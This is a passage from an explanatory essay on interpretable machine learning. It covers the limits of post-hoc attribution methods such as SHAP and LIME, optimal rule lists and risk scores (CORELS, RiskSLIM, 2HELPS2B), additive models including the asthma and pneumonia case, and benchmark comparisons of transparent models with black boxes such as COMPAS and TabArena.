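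Two explainers can agree and both be misleading, so training models to make explainers agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, does not guarantee faithful explanations. People can also deliberately cause such explainers to give misleading results.

### What an attribution says about changing an input

A refused applicant may take a negative share for income to mean that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's share depends only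 on that input's function.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. Suppose a model uses only income, gives an applicant an approval score of 0.4, and has an average score of 0.6. Completeness forces the share for income to be $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. But the score could rise or fall with slightly more income, because two models can agree at her income and on the average while sloping in opposite directions around her. With more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near a case and any share, some model has both. A test that sees only the share therefore satisfies

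$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than a coin toss. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one that is absent, both in the worst case.

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to vary freely away from the case being explained, which includes neural networks but not linear models. It also describes the worst case, and real networks might be less extreme, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and tested, for 20 test cases, how well explanation methods could tell whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients,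 SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because it treated single pixels as the inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that used SHAP and concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival hazard. Values near zero do not justify that conclusion.

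The suggested remedy is to run the model many times with the input changed. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the sensitivities in question without false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Rerunning the model is also a post-hoc method, so the theorem counts against using a summary to answer a what-if question, not against studying a black box from outside. The applicant who wants to know whether less debt would help is better off with a rerun than with a SHAP value.

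### Where post-hoc explanations help

The best evidence for these methods concerns finding faults in a model. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models that used at most ten words per product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, although it comes from models simple enough to understand without LIME.

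In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the planted fault was obvious and the same students answered both times, the results probably overstate how well the method works. Still, a partial explanation was enough for the students to reject the classifier, since they only needed to know that it was detecting snow, not everything it computed.

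Even Rudin accepts this use. She describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of equipment, and says that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation of the black box would have exposed the problem.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can explain another model's predictions. They used 39,239 past loans to train a logistic regression and XGBoost, a more complex model that combines many decision trees. They then asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash which inputs had mattered most for individual predictions. When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the language models almost always repeated the right top inputs. Without it, their answers generally matched that ranking poorly, and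 adding worked examples to the prompt helped consistently only for the logistic regression.

The reference for the logistic regression came from the regression's own weights, so a poor match means the language model's explanation was unfaithful. XGBoost's reference was SHAP, which is itself a post-hoc explanation, so a poor match there shows only that two explanations disagreed. If a bank used a language model to turn SHAP values into a letter, the letter would read fluently but could be no more faithful than the SHAP values.

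## Rule lists, point scores and additive models

When people can read a model's own computation, they don't have to check whether a separate explanation is faithful to it. But someone first has to find a readable model that also predicts well. For structured data, builders mostly use one of three forms: a short list of if-then rules, a sum of whole-number points, or a sum of curves with one curve per column.

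People wrote such models by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole model by the sociologist Ernest Burgess that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Newer methods produce models that look handmade, but an algorithm chooses the rules or points from data.

### Error plus a charge for size

To search for the best model, an algorithm needs a definition of "best". Rudin's definition adds a charge for size to the error:

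$$\min_{f}\;\bigl(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}\;+\;\lambda \times \text{size}(f)\bigr).$$

Size can mean the number of rules in a list or the number of endpoints in a tree. The constant λ is the penalty for each additional rule, measured in errors. If λ = 0.01, a longer list is better only if each extra rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point, or about 62 of the 6,217 training cases. If λ is 0, there is no penalty and the list can grow until it memorizes the data. If λ is very large, the best list has no rules and makes the same prediction for everyone.

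Older programs such as CART and C4.5 build a tree one condition at a time, keeping whichever condition looks best at that moment instead of searching for the best overall tree. A poor early choice can force them to add many conditions later, and Rudin says that such trees might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. If the tree predicts badly, its builders can't tell whether readable trees are too simple for the problem or the program missed a good one. Rudin proposes banning black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, but a company could run a weak search and report that no such model exists.

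### CORELS

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) finds the rule list with the lowest possible error plus charge for size, and proves that no other list does better. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested it on the Broward County records that ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. It produced this list for predicting whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

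- if the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- otherwise, predict no.

A person aged 22 with two prior offences doesn't meet the first condition because of their age, but does meet the second, so the model predicts a new charge without evaluating the rest of the list. At 24, the same person would meet none of the three conditions, and the model would predict no new charge.

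Anyone can check a list this short for strange results. A 22-year-old woman with three prior offences gets a yes, but a 19-year-old woman with the same record gets a no. It is hard to believe that the younger woman is safer. The data probably include too few women like her for another rule to improve accuracy enough to justify a longer list.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible lists. CORELS started from 13 yes-or-no features and combined them into about 122 conditions, which can form about 25 billion five-rule lists. To avoid scoring them all, CORELS uses branch and bound, a method that builds lists from the top down and discards a partial list as soon as no extension of it could beat the best list found so far.

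This works because the first true condition decides a case. Rules added at the bottom never change a prediction that an earlier rule has made, so the mistakes of the first few rules stay in every list that starts with them. For a beginning of $K$ rules, any list that continues it must therefore satisfy

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{size} \;\ge\; \text{errors made by the first } K \text{ rules} + \lambda K.$$

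Suppose the penalty per rule is λ = 0.005, and the best list so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. CORELS then tries two opening rules that already get 34.5% of all cases wrong. Any list that starts with them must total at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so CORELS skips all such lists, including about 1.7 million with five rules.

Other bounds shrink the search further. Each rule in the best list has to decide at least a share λ of the cases, because deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and can't add more errors than the number of cases it decided. If two beginnings contain the same conditions in a different order, they leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate order. Angelino and colleagues report that they could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this step. CORELS also counts errors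 that no list can avoid. For example, if two people have identical features but only one faced a new charge, any list will misclassify one of them.

When CORELS has no beginnings left to extend, it has scored or ruled out every list, so the best one it found is provably optimal. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that, given enough time and memory, the order of the search affects how long this takes but not the result. In Angelino and colleagues' experiments, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. With many input columns, it may have to stop early and return a list that isn't optimal, according to *Fairwashing* (2019).

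The proof of optimality shows only that no list built from the chosen conditions has a lower total on the training data at the chosen λ. People still choose the conditions. For example, Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's age groups with narrower ones for young adults.

The best list can also change when the data change slightly. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times with λ = 0.005, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. In seven runs, the best list had three rules, much like the list above but with the second rule limited to ages 21–22. In the other three, it had an extra rule that predicted a new charge for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore depends on which records the researchers left out, even though each list is provably optimal for its own data.

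Angelino and colleagues also let CORELS use race, but none of the optimal lists included it. Lists based only on age, sex and prior offences still wrongly flagged black people much more often than white people, as COMPAS did. One likely reason is that black people in these records were younger on average and had longer criminal histories than white people (4.4 crimes against 2.6).

### RiskSLIM and the trouble with rounding

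A rule list like this one gives only a yes or a no. Doctors often prefer a risk score, which adds up a few points and converts the total into a probability. CHADS₂, a stroke risk score, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the items and the points.

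RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced, chooses them from data instead. If $b_j$ is the number of points for item $j$ and $x_{ij}$ is the value of that item for person $i$, the person's score and risk are

$$s_i = b_0 + \sum_j b_j x_{ij}, \qquad \text{risk}_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_i}}.$$

RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\bigr) \;+\; C_0 \times (\text{number of items with nonzero points}),$$

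where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened to person $i$ and −1 if it didn't. Each $b_j$ must be a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5, while the constant $b_0$ can have a wider range. The constant $C_0$ plays the role of λ.

The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event happens, the loss is 0.05 for a prediction of 95% and 3.0 for a prediction of 5%. Minimizing this loss tends to produce calibrated risks, meaning that about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event.

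One shortcut for building a point score is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several such rounding methods on six datasets. The table shows the results for 22,530 released prisoners, where the models had to predict new arrests from at most five items. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who was arrested again than to a random person who wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

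| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Round each weight to the nearest whole number | 7.3% | 0.555 |
| Stretch the weights so that the largest is 5, then round | 24.2% | 0.692 |
| Replace each weight with 1 or −1 | 21.8% | 0.698 |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust the points, keep the best | 1.4% | 0.676 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.4% | 0.699 |

Simple rounding turns every weight below 0.5 into zero, and in this case it left a single item. On a telemarketing dataset, it removed all the items and gave everyone the same risk of 11.9%. Calibration error alone is a poor guide to whether a model is useful. This model was useless for telling people apart, yet its calibration error on the training data was 0.6%, the lowest of any method, because 11.3% of the people had the outcome.

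Multiplying the weights before rounding them keeps more of the items, but it makes the probabilities too extreme. For example, a score of 1 corresponds to a predicted risk of 73%, and multiplying it by 5 raises that to 99%. The model still ranks people in nearly the right order, so its AUC hardly drops. A court that used only the ranking might not notice the problem, but it would badly overestimate many people's risk if it read the numbers as probabilities.

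RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the six datasets and the best or joint best AUC on five. But the more careful rounding method in the fourth row did about as well on some datasets, and it was better calibrated than RiskSLIM for the released prisoners. The results are strong evidence against crude rounding, but not against rounding in general.

### How cutting planes find the points

RiskSLIM has to search over whole numbers, so it cannot simply follow the slope of the loss downhill as an ordinary regression does. It relies on the fact that the logistic loss, as a function of the points, is shaped like a bowl. A flat plane that touches a bowl at one place lies on or below it everywhere. If $L$ is the loss and $b^t$ is one choice of points, then for every other choice $b$,

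$$L(b) \;\ge\; L(b^t) + \nabla L(b^t)\cdot(b - b^t).$$

The right-hand side is the plane, called a cutting plane, and it is much cheaper to work with than the loss itself. A basic cutting-plane algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It finds the whole-number points that minimize the highest of its planes plus the charge for items.
2. It calculates the true loss at those points and keeps the model if it is the best so far.
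3. It adds a new plane that touches the bowl at those points.

The planes never lie above the bowl, so the minimum in step 1 can't be higher than the true minimum. This lower limit rises as the algorithm adds planes. When it equals the total of the best model found so far, that model is provably optimal.

The basic algorithm slows down because step 1 is itself a search over whole numbers, and each new plane makes it harder. On artificial data with 20 items and 50,000 cases, it stalled in its 86th round and still had a poor model after six hours. Ustun and Rudin replaced the repeated searches with a single branch-and-bound search. Their version divides the possible points into regions and temporarily allows fractions within each one, which makes each problem quick to solve. If the answer contains a fraction, such as 2.4 points, the algorithm splits the region into "at most 2" and "at least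 3". Otherwise, it adds a plane at that answer. On the same data, this version had a model within 10% of the optimum after nine minutes and the best model after about four hours.

A proof of optimality can settle arguments about requirements. Suppose a hospital insists on at most five items, and the provably best five-item score predicts poorly. The hospital then knows that the problem is the limit rather than the search, at least on its training data. But RiskSLIM doesn't always finish the proof. When limited to five items and 20 minutes per model, it finished on two of the six datasets. On a dataset of spam e-mails, it could not rule out a model with an objective value 27.8% lower.

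*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) omits this proof to gain speed. Its algorithm first fits a regression with few items and decimal weights, keeping several promising combinations as it adds items. It then swaps individual items to find other models that fit almost equally well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various factors and rounds them to whole numbers in a way that keeps the loss low.

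Unlike the crude method in the table, FasterRisk keeps the multiplier and divides the total by it before calculating the risk. For example, weights of 0.4 and 1.2 become 1 and 3 points with a multiplier of 2.5, and dividing the total by 2.5 recovers the original predictions exactly. RiskSLIM has no multiplier, so it would have to use 0 or 1 in place of 0.4. FasterRisk usually takes seconds or minutes and produces several scores, so a doctor can choose the one that makes the most medical sense. If all of them are poor, a better one might still exist.

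### A seizure score in hospital

The best-known product of RiskSLIM is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a patient in hospital will have seizures. Many seizures in very ill patients cause no visible movement, so doctors can only detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording takes equipment and specialist time, and hospitals have to decide who needs it. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built the score from 5,427 recordings. Its name is a reminder of the items:

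| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| **2H**: a rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 hertz | 1 |
| **E**: sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated abnormal spikes) | 1 |
| **L**: certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| **P**: "plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| **S**: an earlier seizure | 1 |
| **2B**: brief rhythmic discharges that may be very short seizures | 2 |

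Consider a patient who had a seizure before the recording began. Her EEG contains isolated spikes and a slow repeating pattern on the left side, but none of the other signs. She gets one point each for S, E and L, for a total of 3. The published risks follow the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-\text{total}}},$$

which gives 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% for totals from 0 to 5, and at least 95% above that. Her risk is therefore 50%. If the EEG also contained brief rhythmic discharges, her total would be 5 and her risk 88%. A doctor can do all of this at the bedside without a computer.

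In the 2017 study, the score had an AUC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 2.7%. Struck and colleagues tested it again in 2020 on about 2,100 patients. Based on the results, they recommended one hour of EEG recording for patients with a total of 0, about 12 hours for those with a total of 1, and at least 24 hours for those with higher totals. Hospitals can use these recommendations to free EEG machines for patients at higher risk.

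The score shows that a readable model can be useful in a high-stakes setting, but its inputs take skill to produce. A specialist has to read the raw EEG and decide whether it contains a lateralized pattern or a "plus" feature. The six-line sum explains how those judgments determine the estimated risk, but not how the specialist reached them.

### Additive models

Points make sudden jumps. In CHADS₂, a patient gets the age point on her 75th birthday and not the day before. An additive model replaces the points for each column with a curve:

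$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Here $f_0$ is a constant, and each $f_i$ depends only on column $i$, so one can draw it as a graph. To predict a patient's risk, one reads the height of each graph at her values and adds the heights. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total goes through the same formula that turns a score into a probability.

A model of this form can't represent a combined effect, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients. Builders can therefore add terms for a few chosen pairs of columns:

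$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{chosen pairs}} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Additive models can include terms for pairs of columns, and people can still read each one as a coloured grid. The models stop at pairs because a term for four or five columns together would be hard to read. Fitting pairs also takes a lot of computation, and Gao and colleagues credit explainable boosting machines, which Nori and colleagues introduced in 2019, with making it efficient.

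An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from thousands of very small decision trees. It starts with flat curves. Using only the first column, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that column's curve. It does the same for each of the other columns in turn, then repeats the cycle many times. Because each step is so small, the order of the columns matters little. Every tree uses only one column, so the software can add up each column's trees and store the result as a single graph. It then finds the pairs of columns that would most reduce the remaining errors and fits terms for them in the same way.

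The finished graphs are the model itself, so redrawing a curve changes the predictions.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous example of an additive model concerns a dangerous pattern in medical records, in which asthma appeared to lower a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another model trained on the same data contained the asthma pattern as a readable rule.

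The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, it would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided not to use it because they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody knew about.

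Caruana and colleagues returned to these data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model with pairwise interactions on the records of 14,199 patients. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time doctors could see the term and remove or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

The asthma term would have improved predictions for new patients as long as hospitals kept treating asthma the same way, so testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the problem. Angelino and colleagues similarly warn that CORELS's rule lists predict outcomes and should not be used to set policy as if they described causes.

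Researchers could also have found the problem with a post-hoc test, by running the neural network on each patient twice, with and without asthma, and seeing the risk fall. But they would first have had to suspect asthma, or else test every column and every important combination. In the additive model, all the terms are there to inspect, though somebody with medical knowledge still has to look at them and recognize that one makes no sense.

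### What these models cost

The three forms require very different amounts of computation. An explainable boosting machine runs easily on ordinary data, but no known method can quickly find a provably best rule list or risk score in the worst case. CORELS and RiskSLIM finish on many real datasets because their bounds eliminate most of the possibilities, but they are not guaranteed to finish on a new one.

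Expert time is often the main expense in building an interpretable model. Experts have to decide which columns make sense and which constraints the model should satisfy, and Rudin admits that many organizations have no analysts trained to do this. She argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time. Software such as RiskSLIM can save some of that time. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding and removing items and rounding weights, before he used it.

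These models can also be hard to understand as a whole, especially additive models. An additive model with 40 columns and ten pairs of columns has 50 graphs. It is decomposable, because each graph is easy to understand by itself, but not simulatable, because few people could hold all 50 in mind or work out a prediction without a computer.

### When correlated columns mislead

The terms of a readable model can mislead when columns carry nearly the same information. Suppose a hospital records blood pressure in both arms, and the two readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. These three models then make identical predictions:

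$$3x_1 + 0x_2, \qquad 1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2, \qquad 10x_1 - 7x_2.$$

Someone reading the first would conclude only the left arm matters. The second makes each reading look half as important, and the third suggests that high pressure in the right arm is good for the patient. All three describe the computation faithfully but give a poor idea of how blood pressure relates to risk.

When two readings are correlated, a method that penalizes every item, such as RiskSLIM, will usually keep one and give the other zero points, so a doctor may wrongly think that the second reading contains no useful information. An explainable boosting machine fits the columns in turn and tends to split the effect between them. Pairwise terms add a further ambiguity, because one can move part of a curve $f_i$ into a grid $f_{ij}$ without changing any prediction, so the software needs a convention for where to put it.

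Correlation also makes a model harder to correct. If the hospital deletes the asthma column and retrains the pneumonia model, correlated columns such as wheezing could pick up part of the misleading reduction in predicted risk, where it would be harder to spot. It is safer to keep asthma in during training, so that its own term absorbs most of the effect, and then change that term. The doctors should still check the terms for related conditions, because those may have absorbed some of the effect.

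## How accurate transparent models are

A rule list or point score is easiest to justify if it predicts as well as the black box it would replace, and Rudin thinks it often can. She writes that on structured data with meaningful columns, complex classifiers such as deep neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) often perform no better than much simpler ones such as logistic regression and rule lists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, suggests that readers may find it "absolutely magical" how many real-world datasets allow models that are both simple and accurate.

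Rudin's claim applies to models trained after analysts have cleaned the data and built sensible columns. She exempts raw inputs such as images, where deep learning has brought major gains and the choice of algorithm clearly matters. Because she says "often", no single dataset can refute her. The claim is also hard to test because a defender can always blame a simple model's poor performance on badly prepared columns.

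The belief that readable models must be less accurate had little evidence behind it when Rudin challenged it. In 2016, the US military research agency DARPA illustrated a call for proposals with a chart in which learning methods that were easier to explain were less accurate. Rudin points out that the chart's axes had no units and that the chart did not come from data.

### Rearrests, loans and manholes

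Rudin's best-known case is COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times on the Broward County records of 6,907 people, each time training a rule list on nine tenths of the people and testing it on the rest. The rule lists were right about 66.5% of people on average, and COMPAS about 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time.

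With 6,907 people, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the rule lists' half-point lead could easily be due to chance. A real difference of a point in either direction could also have gone undetected.

The comparison favours the rule lists in two ways. CORELS was trained on the same county's records, while COMPAS was already about a decade old when the county assessed these people in 2013 and 2014. Reducing the ten COMPAS levels to yes or no also discards information. Since COMPAS is probably a fairly simple formula, the tie mostly shows that a public model can match a secret one. For the dispute about complicated models, it matters more that Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists were as accurate as approaches such as random forests, both on these records and on New York police records of people officers stopped and searched for weapons.

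In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) compared transparent models with black boxes on 12 prediction problems, covering six types of crime over six months and two years. They used records from Broward County and Kentucky, and counted a new charge only if it led to a conviction. The black boxes were not significantly better on any of the 12 problems. The transparent models, which included RiskSLIM scores and explainable boosting machines, generally predicted better than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published score that several US states use. A significance test can miss a small advantage for black boxes, but 12 consistent results make a large one unlikely, at least for criminal records of this kind.

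The second case is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators submitted an additive model instead, and it won the competition's Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data, but she gives no figures. The prize is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, since a contest about explanations presumably didn't reward accuracy alone.

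The third case shaped Rudin's views most. Old electrical cables under New York's streets sometimes make manholes smoke, catch fire or explode. Rudin worked with the utility Con Edison to rank the manholes by risk, so that crews could inspect the worst ones first. AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022) reports that the team tried everything from the most basic methods to the most powerful. Rudin writes that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same dataset.

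The team gained more by reworking the data, though Rudin doesn't quantify the improvement. The records included cable accounts going back to the 1890s and free-text repair tickets on which staff had written "service box" in at least 38 ways. One column, the share of neutral cables (grounding cables that normally carry no current) in each manhole, was misleading. Manholes with a high share had often already had a serious event, because crews installed new neutrals when they made repairs afterwards, so the column was no use for predicting new events.

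According to AIhub, acting on the top 10% of the final ranking could have reduced manhole events in the test period by up to 44%. This figure comes from a small sample, 8 of the 18 Bronx manholes that had a serious event in 2009. One manhole more or less would have changed it by more than five percentage points.

Rudin argues from the manhole case that people who can read a model notice sooner which parts of the data need fixing. She says the most accurate models at the end of the project were sparse ones, built from columns the team had reworked in this way. On her account, more interpretability can lead to more accuracy, contrary to the supposed trade-off between them. The case doesn't show that readable models benefit more from good data, since cleaner data would have helped a black box too.

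### Logistic regression in medicine

Rudin contributed to all these studies, but medicine has plenty of evidence from people with less of a stake in the answer, because medical researchers had used logistic regression for decades before machine learning arrived. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that had tried both on clinical prediction problems. According to *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, the two had the same AUC on average in comparisons with a low risk of bias, and machine learning did better only in those with a high risk of bias.

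This second result seems more likely to come from a common mistake in such studies, which is to let information about the test patients get into the training process. A flexible model can memorize more of that information than a weighted sum can, so the mistake raises its score more. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* instead calls the result a potential advantage of machine learning.

The tie concerns only how well the models rank patients, because too few of the studies reported calibration for the review to compare it. Many clinical datasets are also small. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* describes the evidence for machine learning's superiority as inconclusive and notes that a shortage of patients may hurt machine learning more than regression. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* adds that machine learning has done better in healthcare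 when the datasets were large and had many parameters. So some of the parity in medicine may only reflect small datasets. The finding is still useful for a hospital with 800 records, but it wouldn't carry over to a national insurer with millions.

A logistic regression with 200 inputs would also count as the simple method in such a review, though it is hardly readable.

In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose shifting the debate from model choice to data quality. Rudin drew much the same lesson from her work on manholes.

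### The newest methods for tables

Rudin wrote in 2018 that no algorithm clearly dominated on structured data. Researchers have since put a lot of work into neural networks for tables, and the most striking result is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained one large network on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, it predicts a missing outcome without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat carefully tuned tree-based methods. It is very hard to interpret, because each prediction depends on the large network's weights and on the whole table at once.

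*TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that compares such methods on 51 real datasets and adds new ones as they appear. Its main score is an Elo rating, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) uses the same scoring, in which a random forest with default settings has exactly 1,000 points and a method with 400 more points than another should win about 91% of their pairings.

Elo counts who wins but ignores by how much. A method that was better by a hair on every dataset would have an enormous rating. For the size of the loss, TabArena has a second measure called improvability, which for each dataset is

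$$\frac{\text{error of this method} - \text{lowest error of any method}}{\text{error of this method}} \times 100\%,$$

averaged over the datasets. It gives the share of a method's error that one could remove by switching to the best method for each dataset. The table shows some of the results from 2025. RealMLP is a neural network, and CatBoost adds up many decision trees. "Tuned" means that the researchers searched for good settings, and "ensembled" that they combined several trained versions.

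| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1569 | 6.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1489 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1432 | 9.0% |
| TabPFNv2, tuned and ensembled | 1414 | 8.3% |
| Linear, tuned and ensembled | 919 | 30.6% |
| Linear, tuned | 882 | 31.4% |
| Linear, default settings | 856 | 32.7% |

Linear models did badly. By the Elo formula, the best linear entry should lose to RealMLP about 98% of the time, and even to an untuned random forest about 61% of the time. No linear entry had the lowest error on any dataset. None of the 11 highest-rated entries was a transparent model.

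The loss in accuracy is also substantial. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best method on a dataset has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10. A linear model with an improvability of 30.6% would then have an error of 0.10/0.694 ≈ 0.144, or an AUC of about 0.856, a loss of more than four points that would matter to most hospitals.

But improvability is relative, so it can make a small difference look large. If the best method has an AUC of 0.99 and the linear model 0.98, the improvability is 50%, even though both models rank nearly everyone correctly. If the AUCs are 0.70 and 0.69, it is only about 3%. An average of 31% is compatible with near-ties on noisy problems and large relative gaps on clean ones, so a parole board can't tell from it how much accuracy it would lose.

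The black boxes have kept improving. *TabAbax* (2026) gives a later TabArena leaderboard with 99 methods, on which a model called Kumo-Tabular has an Elo rating of 1,957 and wins about 95% of its pairings. The linear models have not caught up. On a leaderboard in the same work with fewer methods, the tuned and ensembled linear model has a rating of 949, wins 29% of its pairings, and has an improvability of 31.0%. (The ratings of 1,957 and 949 come from different pools of opponents, so one can't subtract one from the other.)

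A point score is a linear model with whole-number weights, so on the same columns it cannot fit the training data better than an unrestricted linear model, and it will usually lose at least as much accuracy. An additive model can also fit curves and pairwise terms, so the results in the linear rows tell us little about how much accuracy it would lose.

The most favourable evidence for additive models comes from *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), in which Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After tuning all of them extensively, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. However, additive models could disprove a strict trade-off by winning on some datasets and still be somewhat less accurate on average. Broader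 evidence is scarce because most large benchmarks leave out most interpretable models, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* points out. That study compared 16 interpretable models across a large public collection of datasets, which helps someone choose among them but not decide whether to use one at all.

### What tilts the comparisons

Rudin blames part of the apparent accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes on how researchers publish. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement over existing methods. This encourages researchers to leave out strong baselines and unfavourable datasets, and to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She also objects to comparing a decision tree from CART, which dates from 1984, with a 2018 deep network and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate.

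Weak tuning doesn't explain the linear model's poor results on TabArena. Tuning and ensembling lowered its improvability from 32.7% to 30.6%, while CatBoost with default settings was already at 9.0%. Rudin writes that an algorithm's settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. That looks about right among the leading black boxes on TabArena, which differ by only a few points, but it doesn't hold when they are compared with linear models.

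Rudin could more reasonably object that TabArena holds the data fixed. Nobody looks at the linear model, notices, for example, that risk rises steeply after age 75, and adds a column for it. The gains in her manhole project came from that kind of work. Without it, a linear model is at a disadvantage against methods that detect such patterns automatically. But the benchmark does reflect the situation of an organization with no analyst to do this work.

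Other biases favour the transparent models. The cases advocates cite most involve rearrest, default and equipment failure, where chance plays a large part, and all methods tend to be about equally accurate on noisy problems. Suppose that the records fully determine what will happen for 30 of every 100 defendants, and that the other 70 are coin flips. A perfect model would be right about 65 people on average, the 30 plus half of the 70. A cruder model that gets only 27 of the 30 right would score 62, three points lower, although it missed a tenth of the predictable outcomes. If the records determined all 100 outcomes, missing a tenth would lower the score by ten points.

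The accuracy of about 66% in Broward County could reflect a limit on how well criminal records predict rearrest. If it does, the tie between CORELS and random forests is weak evidence that short rule lists can capture complicated patterns, because the data may have contained few of them. This hardly matters to the court, which wants to predict rearrests from those records, because a complicated model adds nothing if they contain only simple patterns.

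Rudin's claim therefore holds up best on noisy problems with few cases and well-prepared variables, which are common in criminal justice and clinical medicine. It is harder to defend now than in 2018 as a general rule for tabular data, at least for linear models and point scores.

### Should accuracy come first?

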